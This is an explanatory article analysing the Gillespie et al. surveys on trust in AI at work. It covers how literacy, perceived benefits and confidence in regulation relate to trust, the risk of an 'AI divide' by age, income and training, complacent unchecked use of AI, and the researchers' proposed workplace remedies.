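The predicted gaps add up to 0.96 standard deviations, the same as the actual gap in willingness to trust AI. The match is this close partly by luck, because views on regulation are only one part of the institutional measure. The proportions are still informative, with about 70% of the predicted gap coming from confidence in regulation and only about 15% from knowledge of AI. Between age groups, knowledge differs by about one standard deviation, which predicts a trust gap of 0.11, a third of the actual gap.

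Literacy may matter more than its coefficient shows. Someone who learns to use AI may come to expect more benefit from it, and that part of literacy's effect would appear in the coefficient for benefits.

### Why the model can't show cause

Gillespie and colleagues call the four predictors "drivers" of trust, but they warn against inferring causes from the survey. Each person answered only once. People who already trust AI may be more likely to sign up for a course on it, and they may see less need for new laws and so call the existing ones sufficient. Some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make confidence in institutions and trust in AI rise together even if neither affected the other. The researchers found a similar pattern in the 2022 data, but repeating a survey doesn't remove any of these problems.

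The change between the two surveys is a reason to doubt that using AI more makes people trust it more. In UQ Business School's *Trust in the machine*, an article about the 2022 survey, Gillespie said that the more people use AI at work, the more likely they are to trust it. People who used AI more did trust it more in both surveys. But across the 17 countries covered by both, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 7. The researchers suggest that people had seen the tools make mistakes and adjusted their expectations.

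### Who might be left behind

Concern about division at work predates the 2024 survey. In *A survey of over 17,000 people…*, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues noted that managers usually drive the adoption of AI and are more comfortable with it than other employees, a difference they thought might cause tension. In the UQ article, Gillespie added that fears of redundancy were strongest among manual workers, whose labour-intensive tasks AI might automate. The co-authors also warned that the age and education gaps "may escalate divisions in employment" over time. The survey measured the differences in attitude, but not whether they led to conflict.

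After the 2024 survey, Gillespie and colleagues raised a broader concern that older and lower-income employees, and those without a degree or AI training, may face an "AI divide". They meant that these employees could fall behind in progression, opportunities and benefits because they lack access to AI or the ability to use it.

Low trust is a poor explanation for not using AI. The researchers modelled how often employees use AI at work, among those whose organisations have adopted it. AI literacy was the strongest predictor (.46), followed by the organisation's support for AI (.23), while trust was a much weaker one (.05). Trust and use are correlated at .46, but most of that link disappears once the model includes literacy, workplace support and the effects employees have seen from AI.

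Employees who never use AI at work, 27% of the total, gave similar reasons. They could choose more than one:

| Reason for never using AI at work | Share of non-users (%) |
|---|---|
| Not helpful, required or used for their work | 58 |
| Prefer to work without it | 19 |
| Don't understand how to use it | 14 |
| Not approved or allowed | 14 |
| Don't trust it | 12 |
| No access, or don't want to pay | 12 |

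Cost and lack of access keep relatively few people from using AI, at least among employees who join online panels. Of those who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools. The type of work seems to matter more. In transport, healthcare and government, 43% to 47% of employees use AI regularly, compared with 72% to 85% in IT, finance and media.

The evidence that AI benefits some employees more than others is strong for income, training and occupation, but weak for age and education. The researchers asked employees in organisations that use AI whether it had improved efficiency, quality of work and other outcomes. Positive effects were more common among high earners (72%) than low earners (45%), among people with AI training (65%) than those without (45%), and among managers (67%) than manual workers (49%). They did not report a gap by age or education, which suggests that any difference was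 too small to meet their size threshold. Older employees and non-graduates use AI less and have less training, but where their employers have adopted AI, they seem to benefit about as much as their colleagues.

The researchers did not track anyone's pay or promotions, so the idea that people without AI skills will fall behind in their careers is a forecast. Among employees, 48% worry about being left behind if they don't use AI. This worry is more common in emerging economies (56%) than in advanced ones (42%), although employees in emerging economies use AI more. In Edelman's poll, the fear of being left behind was most common among people on low incomes.

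The income gap is also hard to reconcile with the team's explanation for higher trust in emerging economies. In the University of Melbourne's press release, Gillespie attributed that trust to the "greater relative benefits and opportunities" that AI offers there. The report gives the example of AI filling gaps in access to information and services. By that logic, poorer people within a country should also have the most to gain, yet they report the fewest benefits. One possible explanation is that AI can make up for missing services only if people have the skills to use it, and the online samples in emerging economies consist largely of graduates.

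### More trust, less checking

The groups that trust AI most also report more complacent use, which means using AI at work without checking its output, without disclosing it, or against the rules. Among employees who use AI, 65% of those under 35 reported such use, compared with 41% of those aged 55 and over. The figures were 63% for people with AI training and 46% for those without, and 70% for high earners and 47% for low earners.

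These percentages include people who said they did such things only "rarely". The average across all employees who use AI is 56% with those people included, but 38% if only "sometimes" or more often counts. Frequent users also have more chances to be careless, but the researchers still found differences by age, training and income after adjusting for frequency of use. The effect sizes were modest, at .04 for age and .03 for training.

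People with AI training were more careless with AI than people without it, but they were also more likely to say that they usually or always engage critically with it, for example by verifying its output (53% compared with 40%). Someone who uses AI for many tasks may do both, for example by checking a contract line by line but sending an email unread.

Employees in the more trusting groups may also break more rules partly because more of them have workplace rules on AI. Breaches such as uploading company information to public AI tools were most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%), and least common where they had no policy (33%). Employees in the more trusting groups are more likely to say their organisation supports responsible AI use, so they may be more aware of its rules.

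Still, trust predicts less checking. When Gillespie and colleagues modelled critical engagement with AI at work, AI literacy had a coefficient of .41 and trust had one of −.24. An employee one standard deviation above average on both would be expected to check slightly more than average (.41 − .24 = .17). An employee with the same high trust but average literacy would be expected to check less than average. If these links are causal, a campaign that made people trust AI without teaching them about it would do harm by making them check less.

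*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes the harm unchecked AI output can do. Deloitte Australia, a consulting firm, apologised for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government. In the 2024 survey, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

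### Is low trust reasonable?

Gillespie and her co-authors describe lower trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution", given the state of regulation and people's limited knowledge of AI, and say it shouldn't be treated as a deficit. They don't make the same argument for the less trusting groups within a country.

Low earners share high earners' worries about AI, but they have seen fewer benefits, and few of them think current regulation is sufficient. So they have good reason to hesitate before giving an AI system personal data.

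The argument is weaker when people are cautious because they know little about AI. The researchers say that well-placed trust depends on an accurate view of what a system can do, and two thirds of people aged 55 and over report less than moderate knowledge of AI. But confident users may be wrong too. The surveys didn't test whether people's trust matched how well a system works, so they don't show whether older people trust AI too little or younger people trust it too much.

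Careful employees who avoid AI could also lose out if employers start to promote people who use it, even if their doubts are justified.

### Proposed remedies

In the UQ article, Gillespie, Lockey and KPMG's James Mabbott proposed five steps for employers: tell staff where AI is in use, involve them in introducing it, set up proper oversight, train people, and have younger employees mentor older ones. Involving staff most directly addresses the tension between managers and workers. Lockey recommended that employers consult employees before, during and after introducing a system, and let them help design how it is used.

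Mentoring might work best in both directions. Lockey suggested that younger employees explain AI's benefits while older colleagues contribute their experience. In the 2024 results, younger employees knew more about AI but also reported more complacent use, so some of them could learn from a colleague who checks its output.

In 2025 the researchers again recommended training, along with public education about AI, clear rules, and workplaces where people can be open about how they use it. They did not test any of these measures. Voluntary courses could widen the gap, because high earners are more than twice as likely as low earners to want to learn about AI. To reach low earners, employers would probably have to offer training during paid hours and tie it to tasks people already do. The content of the training also matters, because people with AI training report more complacent use.

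The most common reason employees give for not using AI is that their jobs have no use for it. Training in AI tools will do little for these workers, so the researchers' advice on workforce planning and reskilling is more relevant to them. Lockey said that if AI really can do someone's job, the employer should retrain that person in other skills.
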